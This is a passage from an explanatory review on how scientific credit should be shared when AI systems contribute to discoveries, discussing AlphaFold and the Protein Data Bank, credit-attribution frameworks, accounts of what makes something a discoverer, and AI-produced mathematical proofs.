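| Originality | The contributor had a new idea or read the evidence in a new way | An agent judged the array unusual, and scientists thought of having agents read raw DNA |
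| Leadership and independence | The contributor set the aim or worked without detailed instructions | Scientists chose the enzyme family, and agents chose which candidates to pursue |

No single property is necessary or sufficient for credit. A funder may be highly relevant, but another funder could often have paid instead. A student who spends 100 hours pipetting may deserve some recognition for effort, even though many others could have done the same work. A mechanic who keeps a particle accelerator cold is very hard to replace, but her work serves every experiment equally, so she has a weaker claim to any one result than the engineers who designed a detector for it.

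AlphaFold does well on every property except leadership. Clark and Khosrowi suggest that it may deserve more credit for protein structures than Fleming does for penicillin, since at least seven scientists had noticed the mould's effect before him. This is harsh on Fleming, because Florey and Chain built on his work and not on that of the earlier seven. Clark and Khosrowi gave AlphaFold a low mark for leadership partly because it could not choose its own questions. The ART agents still didn't choose the field, but they made many choices within it that AlphaFold could not, so the same criteria would now give an AI system a larger share of the credit.

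One objection to Clark and Khosrowi's account is that machines contribute nothing of their own, because people built and trained them. They reply that parents and teachers don't own everything achieved by the children they raise and teach: "Enabling is not the same as doing". Developers write AlphaFold's learning procedure, but they don't decide what it learns.

If enabling a discovery is different from making it, then the people who built the sequence databases and analysis tools were mostly enabling it too. The distinction that gives the machine a share of the credit therefore reduces the shares of many of the people the distributed-credit view is meant to recognise.

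Another objection is that machines are the wrong kind of thing to receive credit, since they cannot enjoy it and have no careers to advance. Clark and Khosrowi answer that people who dislike attention still deserve credit, and so do the dead. They add that giving humans all the credit would overstate what the humans did, as when a writer takes credit for a ghostwriter's work. Their best reply is that credit has two purposes. One is to record accurately who contributed what, and that record can include a machine. The other is to reward people so that they keep working, and there it may be right to favour humans. This distinction makes it easier to accept crediting AI systems alongside people, because listing a system in the record need not take a job or a grant from anyone.

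Clark and Khosrowi have weaker answers to the remaining two challenges. The first is that nobody could apply six fuzzy criteria to a project with hundreds of contributors. They reply that the account is meant to encourage a more open attitude, not to calculate scores, and that the complexity was there already. That is fair, but it means that two people who accept the account could still disagree about almost any actual case. The second challenge is that powerful people could use the criteria to exaggerate their own importance. For example, a laboratory head who can shut a project down makes a large difference to it but doesn't deserve praise for that. Clark and Khosrowi agree that the account needs safeguards against this, but leave them for later work.

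### Credit for what generative AI produces

In 2024, Khosrowi, Finn and Clark extended the account to images, text and computer code in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*. They add the property of control, meaning how precisely and reliably a contributor can steer the result. Someone who types "cat on a mat" into an image generator and accepts whatever appears has very little control, and the system has a better claim to the picture than the user does. An artist who starts from her own sketch and corrects the system until the picture matches what she had in mind deserves most of the credit, and the system is close to a tool. So the same program can count as a tool in one case and a co-creator in another.

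Directness also matters more in this version because it determines how much the other properties count. Developers therefore rarely qualify as co-creators of a particular output, although they remain partly responsible for general faults such as a tendency to produce racist images.

The people who made the training data are a more complicated case. Someone whose 27 ordinary cat photographs ended up in a training set makes no visible difference to any later picture. A digital artist with a distinctive style makes a large difference to pictures in that style, and Khosrowi and colleagues think the artist may be a distant co-creator of them. Their real example is a computer scientist at Texas A&M University who complained that GitHub's coding assistant produced large chunks of his copyrighted code from a short prompt. Finding out how much his work mattered would mean removing it from the training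 data, retraining the system and checking whether its code was still as good.

This is more useful for assigning scientific credit than a general appeal to "everyone in the training data" because it identifies particular people. Most of the DNA records that the ART agents searched made no difference to the result, but the viral record in which an agent noticed the array did. The people who sequenced that virus have a much better claim than other depositors, although their contribution was indirect because they were not looking for ART.

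Khosrowi and colleagues also explain why users overestimate their own part. A user sees the prompt and the result, but not what the system would have produced from a slightly different prompt or without learning from other people's work. Scientists who direct agents could easily make the same mistake, as could a company describing what its model did.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have produced a prominent statement of the exclusive version, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025, and a smaller working group then spent eight months drafting it. The Declaration's website gives its publication date as 2 June 2026 and lists the International Mathematical Union among its supporters.

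The drafters argue that models trained on published mathematics often fail to cite the work they combine, and that company announcements exaggerate the role of automated tools and undervalue the earlier human work behind them. Two of their recommendations to individual mathematicians concern credit. In the first, on the humanity of authorship, they say that credit and responsibility "should not be given to automated systems", and that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. In the second, they ask mathematicians to actively look for and credit the sources that made a result possible, and to admit in the paper if they cannot do so satisfactorily.

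The Leiden Declaration's recommendation on authorship treats credit and responsibility as one thing, although a separate recommendation already makes humans responsible for correctness. The declaration asserts the fourth premise without arguing for it, which is understandable in a short statement of professional values. It also reserves credit for humans "within the mathematical community", and it isn't clear whether that includes the engineers who built the model.

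The recommendation on sources does more for the people whose work AI hides, and mathematicians can follow it whatever they think about machines. But it works only if authors are open about using AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites thirteen experiments in which people who admitted to using AI were trusted less than those who stayed silent about it. This gives authors a reason to keep quiet, and readers who don't know that a model was involved won't ask whose work it drew on.

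Some mathematicians care less about who gets the credit. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to expand public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both.

### Must the inventors of calculus share every credit?

If everyone whose work a finding depended on deserves credit, the list seems to go back forever. Almost all of modern physics depends on calculus, so Newton and Leibniz would deserve a share of the credit for nearly every result. The article in The Hindu makes a similar point about the pulsar, asking whether the physicists who predicted neutron stars in the 1930s should have shared Hewish's prize.

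In practice, scientists already stop tracing credit back at some point. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that nobody needs a reference for "grass is green", while a newsworthy claim clearly needs a source, with a large grey area in between. Calculus, like "grass is green", needs no reference. But this custom only shows where people stop, not why they should stop there, so it doesn't answer the objection.

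A better test is how directly a contribution led to the finding. Calculus helps with nearly every problem in physics, so it does not explain why a team made one finding and not another. Newton and Leibniz already have credit for calculus itself. Hewish's telescope was built to find quasars, and Bell Burnell noticed the pulses without looking for neutron stars. The neutron-star theorists similarly deserve little credit for the detection, but much more for the later explanation of what pulsars are.

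The same answer applies to AI. The maintainers of a public sequence database deserve a great deal of credit for the database, which may matter more to biology than any single finding made with it, but only a small share of the credit for ART. A strict supporter of the distributed-credit view might find this disappointing, since it leaves most of the people behind the system outside the discovery itself. But it stops the regress while still recognizing that their work was important.

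The article in The Hindu goes too far when it concludes that any line between discoverers and background is arbitrary. A blurred boundary can still have clear cases on both sides. For example, Bell Burnell was a discoverer of pulsars, and the manufacturer of her chart paper was not. The article is more convincing when it argues that people usually draw the line in favour of those who work at wealthy institutions and come last in the chain of contributors, and leave out the poorly paid workers who label training data.

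### Does credit shared among thousands reward anyone?

The other main objection is that credit loses its value when too many people share it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes credit as the basis for hiring, promotion, grants and reputation in science. If 5,000 people shared the credit for ART equally, each would have 0.02 per cent of it, too little to help anyone get a job. Sharing credit this widely would also weaken the incentive that Strevens saw in the priority rule, because a tiny share of a prize gives nobody a reason to try a neglected method.

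The collective-centred account does not require equal shares of credit, and most contributors to a large project would get very little under its criteria. Khosrowi and colleagues accept that some claims to credit are too small to matter. They see little harm in ignoring everyone who ever wrote about burritos when a freelancer uses a chatbot to write a Mexican restaurant's website. Small claims can matter more in science, because a small contributor may be a young researcher who needs the recognition.

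Another reply is to stop treating credit as a single quantity that people must divide. Many journals already use CRediT, a standard list of roles such as collecting data or writing software, to show what each author did. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) proposes an extension called CRediT-AIR, which would also record how much AI did at each stage and how autonomously, without making it an author. Someone listed as having built a dataset keeps that recognition however many others are listed. This approach looks like the most promising answer to dilution, if hiring committees read the lists. It also fits the inclusive version, because it records the machine's part without rewarding it.

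Money could reward people who cannot be named in a byline. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that credit and income from AI research could become unfairly concentrated, and suggests paying a licence fee to the data provider and a dividend to the model's developer. The main intellectual-property reward would go to the human expert who directed the agents. This avoids dilution but keeps most of the reward with one person. The data provider might be an archive or a publisher, in which case the scientists who made the measurements could still get nothing.

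In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that mathematicians give up an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records, and judge one another more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. It would then matter less if credit were spread among many people, because careers would depend less on owning results. The proposal suits mathematicians, who can show their understanding in conversation, but it would do less for people who maintain a database, whose skill shows mainly in what other scientists can do with it.

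## AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank is the best-documented case of a shared database behind a celebrated AI result. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from measurements that structural biologists around the world had deposited there over almost fifty years. In 2024 two of AlphaFold's makers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry; the archive was acknowledged but not included in the prize. The case is unusually easy to analyse because dozens of rival groups had the same data, and other researchers have since retrained a copy of AlphaFold with most of the data removed.

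### What AlphaFold 2 learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind announced in 2020, uses the order of the amino acids to predict the position of every atom except hydrogen.

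*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains how the program works. AlphaFold first searches sequence databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so positions that vary together are probably close in space. One part of the program uses these patterns to work out which amino acids lie near each other, and another part places them in three dimensions. The program refines the structure by feeding its output back in several times, and estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

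DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on measured structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by 30 April 2018 and on protein sequences, including a collection of 2.2 billion that the team assembled from public sources. In the last round of training, three-quarters of the examples were confident predictions for proteins without a measured structure. These predictions came from an earlier version of AlphaFold 2 that had been trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank.

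### Fifty years of deposits

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures, as Burley recounts in *Economics of Biodata Archiving Viewed Through the Lens of the RCSB Protein Data Bank*. Helen Berman, a chemist, was one of its founders and later directed its American data centre.

Berman and Burley describe the archive's growth in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*. At first, scientists contributed data voluntarily and mailed it on magnetic tape. By the 1980s it was clear that valuable data could be lost, and the biochemist Fred Richards worked with colleagues on a petition to make deposit a condition of publication. The International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines in 1989, and most journals eventually required deposit. The archive reached 10,000 structures by 1999 and 100,000 by 2014, and now has more than 230,000.

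The archive's staff also check each structure's chemistry and geometry, compare its sequence with other databases and standardise the names of its atoms. In the 1990s a working group designed a format that computers could read more easily than the original, which dated from the time of punch cards. Sandwalk (2024) reproduces part of an interview in which Nature asked Berman whether AlphaFold would have been possible without the archive. She thought it would have been "extremely difficult", and her reasons were that experts had checked the data and that computers could read all of it.

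AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 132,000 measured structures, according to *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024). *Impact*, a page by the Protein Data Bank's American data centre, RCSB PDB, reports a 2017 estimate by Rutgers University analysts that replacing the archive's contents would cost $12 billion. At an assumed $100,000 per structure, replacing its more than 200,000 structures would now cost over $20 billion.

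These are rough estimates of what it would cost to repeat the work, and the cost of a structure varies a great deal. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, give a range of $100,000 to $300,000, and report that a large American programme designed for efficiency deposited structures in the archive for fewer than 3 per cent of its chosen proteins. Berman and Burley estimate that storing and checking the data costs about 1 per cent as much as determining the structures.

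Without the archive, DeepMind would have had to spend billions of dollars on experiments, or collect structures from thousands of separate papers, before it could train AlphaFold. BioRN quotes John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, as saying that "public data were essential to the development of AlphaFold."

### Every rival had the same archive

The archive made AlphaFold possible, but it does not explain why DeepMind succeeded when others did not. The CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) contest has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. Competing groups predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers'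 overview (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), reports that 97 groups took part in the fourteenth round, CASP14, in 2020.

In the Protein Structure Prediction Center's official table, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, scored 90.8. The score adds up how many standard deviations each prediction was above the average entry, over 92 protein domains (the parts of proteins that fold separately), so it measures a lead over other groups rather than accuracy. AlphaFold was also far more accurate, with a typical error in placing a protein's backbone of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

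All 97 groups could download the Protein Data Bank. Even the large sequence collection that DeepMind's team had assembled was public, and several rivals used it.

More data did not automatically lead to better predictions in the contest. From 2000 to 2014, sequence databases grew enormously, but the best methods for predicting which amino acids touch stayed at about 20 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to just under 50 per cent in 2016, apparently because of better statistics, and to about 70 per cent in 2018 with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

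Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute AlphaFold 2's lead mainly to new methods. For example, the program produced three-dimensional coordinates directly, while its 2018 predecessor only estimated the distances between amino acids. DeepMind also had unrivalled expertise in deep learning and a larger team than most university laboratories. The other groups together probably had more people and computers but were split into many small competing teams.

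The CASP organisers write that DeepMind's 2018 program was "very clearly and directly built on ideas and methods pioneered in the CASP community". The researchers whose programs it beat therefore have a claim to credit for AlphaFold, as do the scientists who supplied data.

DeepMind's staff also had to help the program during the contest. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that almost all predictions were automatic, but that the researcher on duty stepped in when something looked wrong. One target, a chain of 2,180 amino acids, came out partly unfolded. The team predicted sections of it separately and gave these back to the program as a guide, which raised the average accuracy of its nine domains from 76.7 to 85.4 on a 100-point scale. After the team trained the program on longer stretches of protein, it reached 86.5 without help. Later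 users of AlphaFold would see no sign that people had found the problem and worked around it.

The archive helps explain why anyone could build such a program by 2020, and DeepMind's methods explain why it built one before Baker's group did. The priority convention takes account only of the methods. An open archive gives no competitor an advantage over another, so under this convention it can go uncredited even if every winner needed it.

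DeepMind's own contribution may have been easier to replace than the scores suggest. By 2020, free public prediction services had roughly matched its 2018 program, and in 2021 Baker's group reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's. Under Clark and Khosrowi's criteria, a contribution earns less credit if others could easily have made it. But rivals caught up after DeepMind showed what was possible and described some of its methods, so their success does not show how long they would have taken on their own.

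### How much of the archive did AlphaFold need?

DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2 but not the code for training it, so Ahdritz and colleagues built a copy, OpenFold, trained it from scratch and matched the original's accuracy. They then trained new copies on much less data, some on randomly chosen protein chains and others on chains from only some of the known fold types, which are groups of proteins with a similar overall shape. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the predicted distances between nearby amino acids match experiments.

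| Structures in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Full set, about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 0.81 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 0.64 |
| All fold types except 100 kept for testing | 0.81 |
| Half of the remaining fold types | 0.79 |
| A tenth of them, about 6,400 chains | 0.68 |
| A twentieth of them, about 2,000 chains | 0.57 |

The copy did almost as well as the full version with less than 8 per cent of the structures and less training time. With less than 1 per cent, it still scored slightly higher than DeepMind's 2018 program, which scored 0.62 after learning from more than 100,000 chains. That comparison is only approximate because the two programs were tested on different proteins.

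The variety of the training data mattered more than its quantity. The copy trained on 6,400 chains covering a tenth of the fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. A laboratory that solved the first structure with a new fold therefore probably contributed more to AlphaFold than one that solved the fiftieth structure with a familiar fold.

A prediction can also depend heavily on particular structures. Some proteins switch between two quite different folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé retrained without proteins' alternative shapes. The retrained model predicted 57 per cent of those shapes correctly, but it consistently failed on fold-switching proteins whose second shape was not in its training data. For these proteins, the people who measured the second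 shape made an obvious difference to what AlphaFold could predict.

For most proteins, removing one laboratory's deposits would probably have had no visible effect on AlphaFold, but this does not show that most laboratories contributed nothing. Jumper and colleagues found that removing either of two large sequence collections lowered average accuracy by less than one point out of 100, while removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Each collection could substitute for the other, so removing them one at a time would understate what they contributed together. Any formal method of dividing credit has to deal with this problem.

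The OpenFold experiments also began with a finished design, which DeepMind's researchers had developed with the whole archive available for training and testing. Even the smallest OpenFold runs could draw on the huge sequence databases. So although the experiments show that 10,000 varied structures are nearly enough to train AlphaFold 2, they do not show that anyone could have invented it in 1999, when the archive had that many.

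### Two winners from a team of 34

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Baker for designing new proteins, and to Jumper and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, for developing "an AI model to solve a 50-year-old problem" (*Protein design and folding prediction endorsed by the Nobel Prize for Chemistry*, IUCr Newsletter). The archive, the people who filled it and AlphaFold received no share.

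The main AlphaFold 2 paper lists 34 authors, 19 of them as equal contributors. Jumper is the first author and Hassabis the last. Since a Nobel science prize can go to at most three people, the committee could not have rewarded all 19, even if it had left out Baker. Hassabis and Jumper may have deserved extra credit for leading the project, which is one of Clark and Khosrowi's criteria. But the other 17 have a stronger complaint than anyone at the archive, because they worked directly on AlphaFold and are listed as having contributed equally.

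Many people acknowledged the archive in words. When Hassabis and Jumper won a Lasker Award, a leading American prize for medical research, the biologist James Rothman wrote in *Starting at Go* (2023) that their achievement was "built on decades of experimental protein structure determination". RCSB PDB responded to the Nobel by saying that it also celebrated the scientists who had deposited structures. The laureates acknowledged Berman's contribution, according to USC Dornsife's *Dr. Helen Berman's Key Contributions Enabled Recent Nobel Prize-Winning Breakthroughs*.

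It seems reasonable that depositors did not share this prize. They were trying to understand their own proteins, not to build a prediction program, and they already had credit for the structures they solved. A few had won Nobel Prizes for them. Berman and the others who built the archive have a better claim to separate recognition, because they made the data consistent and freely available, and they receive no credit for that in any single structure paper.

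The prize also left open who discovers a protein's structure when AlphaFold predicts it. The Nobel committee honoured Hassabis and Jumper for inventing the program. By July 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, almost none of which anyone had examined. People who see AlphaFold as an instrument would credit its makers or users with these structures, while people who think an AI can be a discoverer could credit AlphaFold. Both views are compatible with the committee's decision.

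### Do scientists still measure structures?

AlphaFold has not so far made experiments unnecessary or ended the careers of the structural biologists who supplied its data. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared deposits in the Protein Data Bank before and after July 2021, when DeepMind released its first large set of predictions. Scientists kept depositing measured structures at the same rate or slightly faster, and kept publishing them in leading journals. More than 60 per cent of the deposits near the end of the study used data collected after the release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects.

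Scientists now use AlphaFold in experiments that determine protein structures. The most common method fires X-rays at a protein crystal, and researchers usually interpret the resulting pattern by starting from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, they could use this shortcut for just under half of the proteins that had no similar structure in the Protein Data Bank. Afterwards, the share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, when researchers used the shortcut for such proteins, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

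This makes it harder to trace credit through the archive. Researchers who use the shortcut usually name their starting structure, which before AlphaFold was nearly always an earlier deposit that could be traced to the people who made it. An AlphaFold prediction draws on the whole training set, so it can't be traced to anyone in particular. Little credit is lost when no similar structure existed, because there was no single depositor to name. But about 10 per cent of the newer structures that did have a similar one in the archive also started from AlphaFold, and some earlier depositors may have lost a mention as a result.

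In other protein research, Hill and Stein found that papers about proteins without a measured structure rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers about proteins that already had one. In one example, AlphaFold's prediction for a little-known sperm protein helped Andrea Pauli's laboratory propose that three sperm proteins work together to recognise an egg, which the laboratory then tested by experiment. Early drug research did not shift towards the newly predicted proteins, although the data were noisy and drug companies do not publish much of their work.

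AlphaFold's makers may have lost some credit too. By 2024, only about 2 per cent of the protein papers in the study cited any of the three papers that users of AlphaFold's predictions are asked to cite. Hill and Stein suspect that many users ignore the request.

The steady rate of deposits weakens one argument for giving data producers a share of the credit for AI discoveries, which is that they will otherwise stop producing data. Structural biologists received no share of the AlphaFold prize and carried on, presumably because a new structure still gives them a publication. Hill and Stein warn, however, that this may not last. Experts with secure jobs may keep doing familiar experiments that are no longer worth the cost, and better programs may replace more of the work. For now there are good scientific reasons to continue. In one comparison they cite, about 10 per cent of the amino acids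 that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position, and experiments can show what shape a protein takes when a drug binds to it.

Mohnen and Gans are more worried about which structures scientists choose to measure. They estimate that deposits rose by 41 per cent for proteins whose whole structure AlphaFold predicts confidently, relative to what they would have expected without it. This need not contradict Hill and Stein's finding of a steady total, because the estimate compares proteins with one another, and scientists may have moved work from some proteins to others. The increase came from further work on proteins already in the archive. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. The proteins that scientists did solve for the first time were more often close relatives of known ones, and completely new folds became rarer.

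The OpenFold experiments suggest that losing data on new folds would harm a prediction program most. Mohnen and Gans point out that a laboratory that solves an unusual protein's structure may receive none of the value the structure adds to later AI systems. A share of a Nobel Prize would do little to change that laboratory's plans. Funders could do more by paying extra for structures unlike any in the archive, before anyone knows which future programs will use them.

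## The case that an AI system can itself make a discovery

AlphaFold could not have learned anything without the structures that thousands of biologists had measured, and some people conclude from this kind of dependence that an AI system never really discovers anything. Those who think AI systems can make discoveries reply that human scientists depend on other people's work too. This answers the objection, but to show that an AI system has made a discovery, they also need an account of what discovery involves and cases that fit it. Two of the best cases are famous mathematical conjectures that AI systems proved, or helped to prove, in November 2026.

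### The parity argument

The reply from human dependence is a parity argument, which holds people and machines to the same standard:

1. Human discoverers depend on teachers, instruments and earlier results.
2. That dependence does not cancel their claim to a discovery.
3. So dependence alone cannot cancel an AI system's claim either.

Bell Burnell used a telescope that Hewish had designed and a small team had built, and nobody thinks that the students who helped build it discovered the pulsar instead of her. Someone could still reject the second premise by holding that only whole communities discover things. But then Bell Burnell did not discover the pulsar either, so this view gives no reason to treat an AI system differently.

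A critic who accepts both premises has to point to a relevant difference between the two cases. One possible difference is the amount of help, since a language model learns from far more text than any person could read. But a mathematician who has read more than her colleagues doesn't lose credit for her theorems. Another possible difference is that people built the machine to make discoveries. Clark and Khosrowi reply that enabling something is different from doing it. This seems right, since a runner who wins a race has still won it herself, even if a coach trained her for that particular race.

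The most promising difference is an ability that human discoverers have and machines lack, such as understanding. But a critic who chooses this difference is no longer arguing from the AI system's dependence on human-built tools and data. The critic now has to show that discovery requires the ability and that the AI system doesn't have it.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has applied something like the second premise to an AI result. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* quotes Gowers as saying that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human had been credited with the solution and none should be. The people whose theorems the model used get credit for those theorems, but that doesn't mean they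 solved this problem. Gowers's remark is compatible with the model having solved it, and also with the odd but not absurd possibility that the solution has no discoverer.

The parity argument also has a limit. If depending on human work doesn't disqualify an AI system as a discoverer, it doesn't disqualify a microscope either, so there must be some other reason a microscope isn't a discoverer.

### What is an epistemic gap?

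Duede and Friedman explain discovery in terms of epistemic gaps, which are gaps in what a scientific community knows. A discoverer either reveals a gap, by bringing to light a phenomenon that existing knowledge cannot accommodate, or bridges one, by answering a question that was already well defined. On their account, discovery is a kind of success that requires no particular mental state in the discoverer.

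Bell Burnell detected regular pulses that nothing known to astronomers could explain, which revealed a gap in their knowledge. The program FunSearch filled an existing gap by finding a new rule for packing items into bins. Mathematicians already believed that better rules existed but did not know what they were.

Finding something by accident doesn't count as discovering it. Duede and Friedman discuss a Roman child who fell through a hole into the buried remains of Nero's palace. The child exposed something important but did not succeed at revealing a gap in anyone's knowledge, and neither did the farmers who dug up the Terracotta Army. Bell Burnell was lucky too, since Hewish could have given another student the charts to read. But she was a discoverer because she responded to the odd signal by going back to the same patch of sky and collecting more data.

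The account competes with several stricter ones. The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that a finding counts as a discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field, meaning that the finder either reached it by recognisably expert reasoning or can explain why it matters. She also requires finders to have some insight into their own competence. Other philosophers require a general understanding of the field that carries over from one problem to another. Marta Halina, for example, points out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, could not apply its skill to other games.

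Duede and Friedman reject all of these requirements, mainly because of Bell Burnell's case. She could not say what the "scruff" on her charts was, and she learned why it mattered only later, from others. If discovery required that kind of understanding, she would not have discovered the pulsar, a conclusion they regard as absurd.

They probably underrate Bell Burnell. By her own account, she could tell that the scruff looked like neither a quasar nor ordinary interference, which takes some skill with a radio telescope. Her case is good evidence that a discoverer need not understand what she has found, but much weaker evidence that she needs no competence in the field.

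Recent AI systems often behave as though they had the missing abilities, so this matters less for AI than it might seem. Language models can work on problems across many fields. In an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed to prove it but produced a partial result. According to Anthropic, Claude volunteered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. A scientist who did this would be showing that she understood the limits of her competence. A model might give the same advice out of habit, but anyone who judges competence by performance will find it harder to exclude these systems than to exclude AlphaGo.

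### Why a telescope doesn't discover anything

Duede and Friedman still have to explain why instruments don't count as making discoveries. They say that a calculator, or the laboratory method that copies DNA, only speeds up work on problems people already know in principle how to solve, while FunSearch figured out something people could not have reached alone.

Whether people could have reached a result without the system is the wrong test of whether the system discovered it. A radio telescope detects signals that people cannot otherwise detect, so by this test it looks more like a discoverer than a calculator does. FunSearch's makers knew in principle how to find a better packing rule, since they wrote the procedure for generating and testing candidates. It is also hard to establish that people could not have found a result alone, and nobody applies this requirement to human discoverers.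 A biologist who identifies a new species has discovered it even if a colleague would have found it the following week.

The Bell Burnell case suggests a better way to distinguish a discoverer from an instrument. On this view, a discoverer selects the finding from a mass of other material because of something that makes it significant. Bell Burnell's telescope recorded the pulses along with everything else in the sky, and she picked them out and followed them up. FunSearch likewise selected one rule out of about a million attempts, and a Claude agent picked out the ART array from raw DNA. A simple alarm that sounds when a reading passes a threshold would be a borderline case, and its contribution would depend on how much of the judgement people had already built into the threshold.

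Some scientists told Duede and Friedman that a discoverer must have the right standing in the scientific community, for example by taking part in giving and asking for reasons. Duede and Friedman mention Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor whose colleagues rejected his finding that hand-washing reduced deadly fevers in a maternity ward. As a doctor he had some standing, but an outsider with none could have made the same discovery and been ignored. Duede and Friedman concede that most present AI systems would fail a standing requirement, but they regard the requirement as a historical accident of how science is organised, and expect that there will eventually be no good reasons to withhold standing from AI systems.

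### The decisive idea, experiment or proof

Under a narrower test, credit for a discovery goes to whoever supplied the decisive idea, experiment or proof. Duede and Friedman explain what a discovery is, but this test is more useful for identifying the discoverer when many people and machines contributed.

The robot scientist Adam shows how a machine could itself make a discovery. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes how Adam studied yeast genes. It held background biology and competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, and ran them with laboratory robots. It then interpreted the results and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King, whose project built Adam, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. People supplied the biology and chose yeast, but Adam selected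 and performed the experiments that settled which hypothesis was right.

AlphaFold does less well by King's standards. He argues that a predictive program usually has little scientific autonomy because people have already chosen the problem, the form of the answer and the measure of success. He also thinks people are still better at identifying questions that are important and not just tractable.

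The word "decisive" makes the test ambiguous. If a finding needed ten steps, anyone who took one of them can call it decisive, because the finding depended on it. The word is most useful if it describes the step that other people had tried and failed to take, which for a famous conjecture is usually the proof.

### Two proofs in November 2026

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis had both been open for years, so the questions were not too easy and the answers were not already in the training data. The two proofs came about in very different ways.

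| | Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Who posed it | Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis | Bernhard Riemann, in 1859 |
| Who chose the approach | The research system | A mathematician, then the mathematician and Claude together |
| Who worked out the proof | The research system, in three days | Claude and the mathematician, over months |
| How people know it is right | A computer check, plus two scientists who examined it | Several independent computer checks |
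| Whether specialists understand it | Still studying it in early November | Not yet |

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could ever be enormously faster than an ordinary one at answering yes-or-no questions about random data. Known huge quantum speedups, such as Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers, depend on a hidden pattern in the problem. Random data almost never have one.

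They turned this into a question about polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The degree of such a polynomial, d, is the largest number of different inputs multiplied together in one term. The conjecture, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, is that if the output varies by a reasonable amount, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. That influence may shrink as d grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/d, however many inputs there are.

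The link to computing is that a low-degree polynomial describes the behaviour of any quantum algorithm that reads only a little of its data. If there is always a piece of data with a noticeable influence on the answer, an ordinary computer can read that piece, look for the next, and soon estimate the quantum algorithm's answer. Aaronson and Ambainis proved that their conjecture would rule out any exponential quantum advantage for yes-or-no questions on most inputs. Most experts already doubted that such an advantage existed, but for well over a decade mathematicians proved only special cases. In 2019 Aaronson wrote about an attempted proof that turned out to contain a mistake.

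The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced the solution on 6 November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). PSI had built its own research system and ran it with many copies of a non-public Anthropic model. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), the system analysed existing results, proposed new approaches, checked intermediate steps and had a complete proof on the third day. The system then improved the proof twice.

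Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checked every version. Each step of a Lean proof is written as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Two scientists, Jim Halverson and Phiala Shanahan, also examined the proof and its Lean version. Independent review was still under way on 8 November, according to the Ukrainian report. Four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were studying the proof and preparing a shorter explanation for other mathematicians.

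People therefore supplied the question, the reason it mattered, the partial results, the model, the research system and the language used to check the answer, while the system supplied the proof. By Duede and Friedman's account this is a clear discovery, because the gap was well defined and the system bridged it. It also passes the decisive-contribution test, since the proof was what people had failed to find.

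Crediting the AI with the solution still leaves Aaronson and Ambainis the credit for the conjecture and for its connection to quantum computing. Without that connection, few people would care about the influence of one input on a polynomial. Aaronson had more reason than most to stress the human part, yet he writes plainly that "an AI solved a big open problem about quantum computing".

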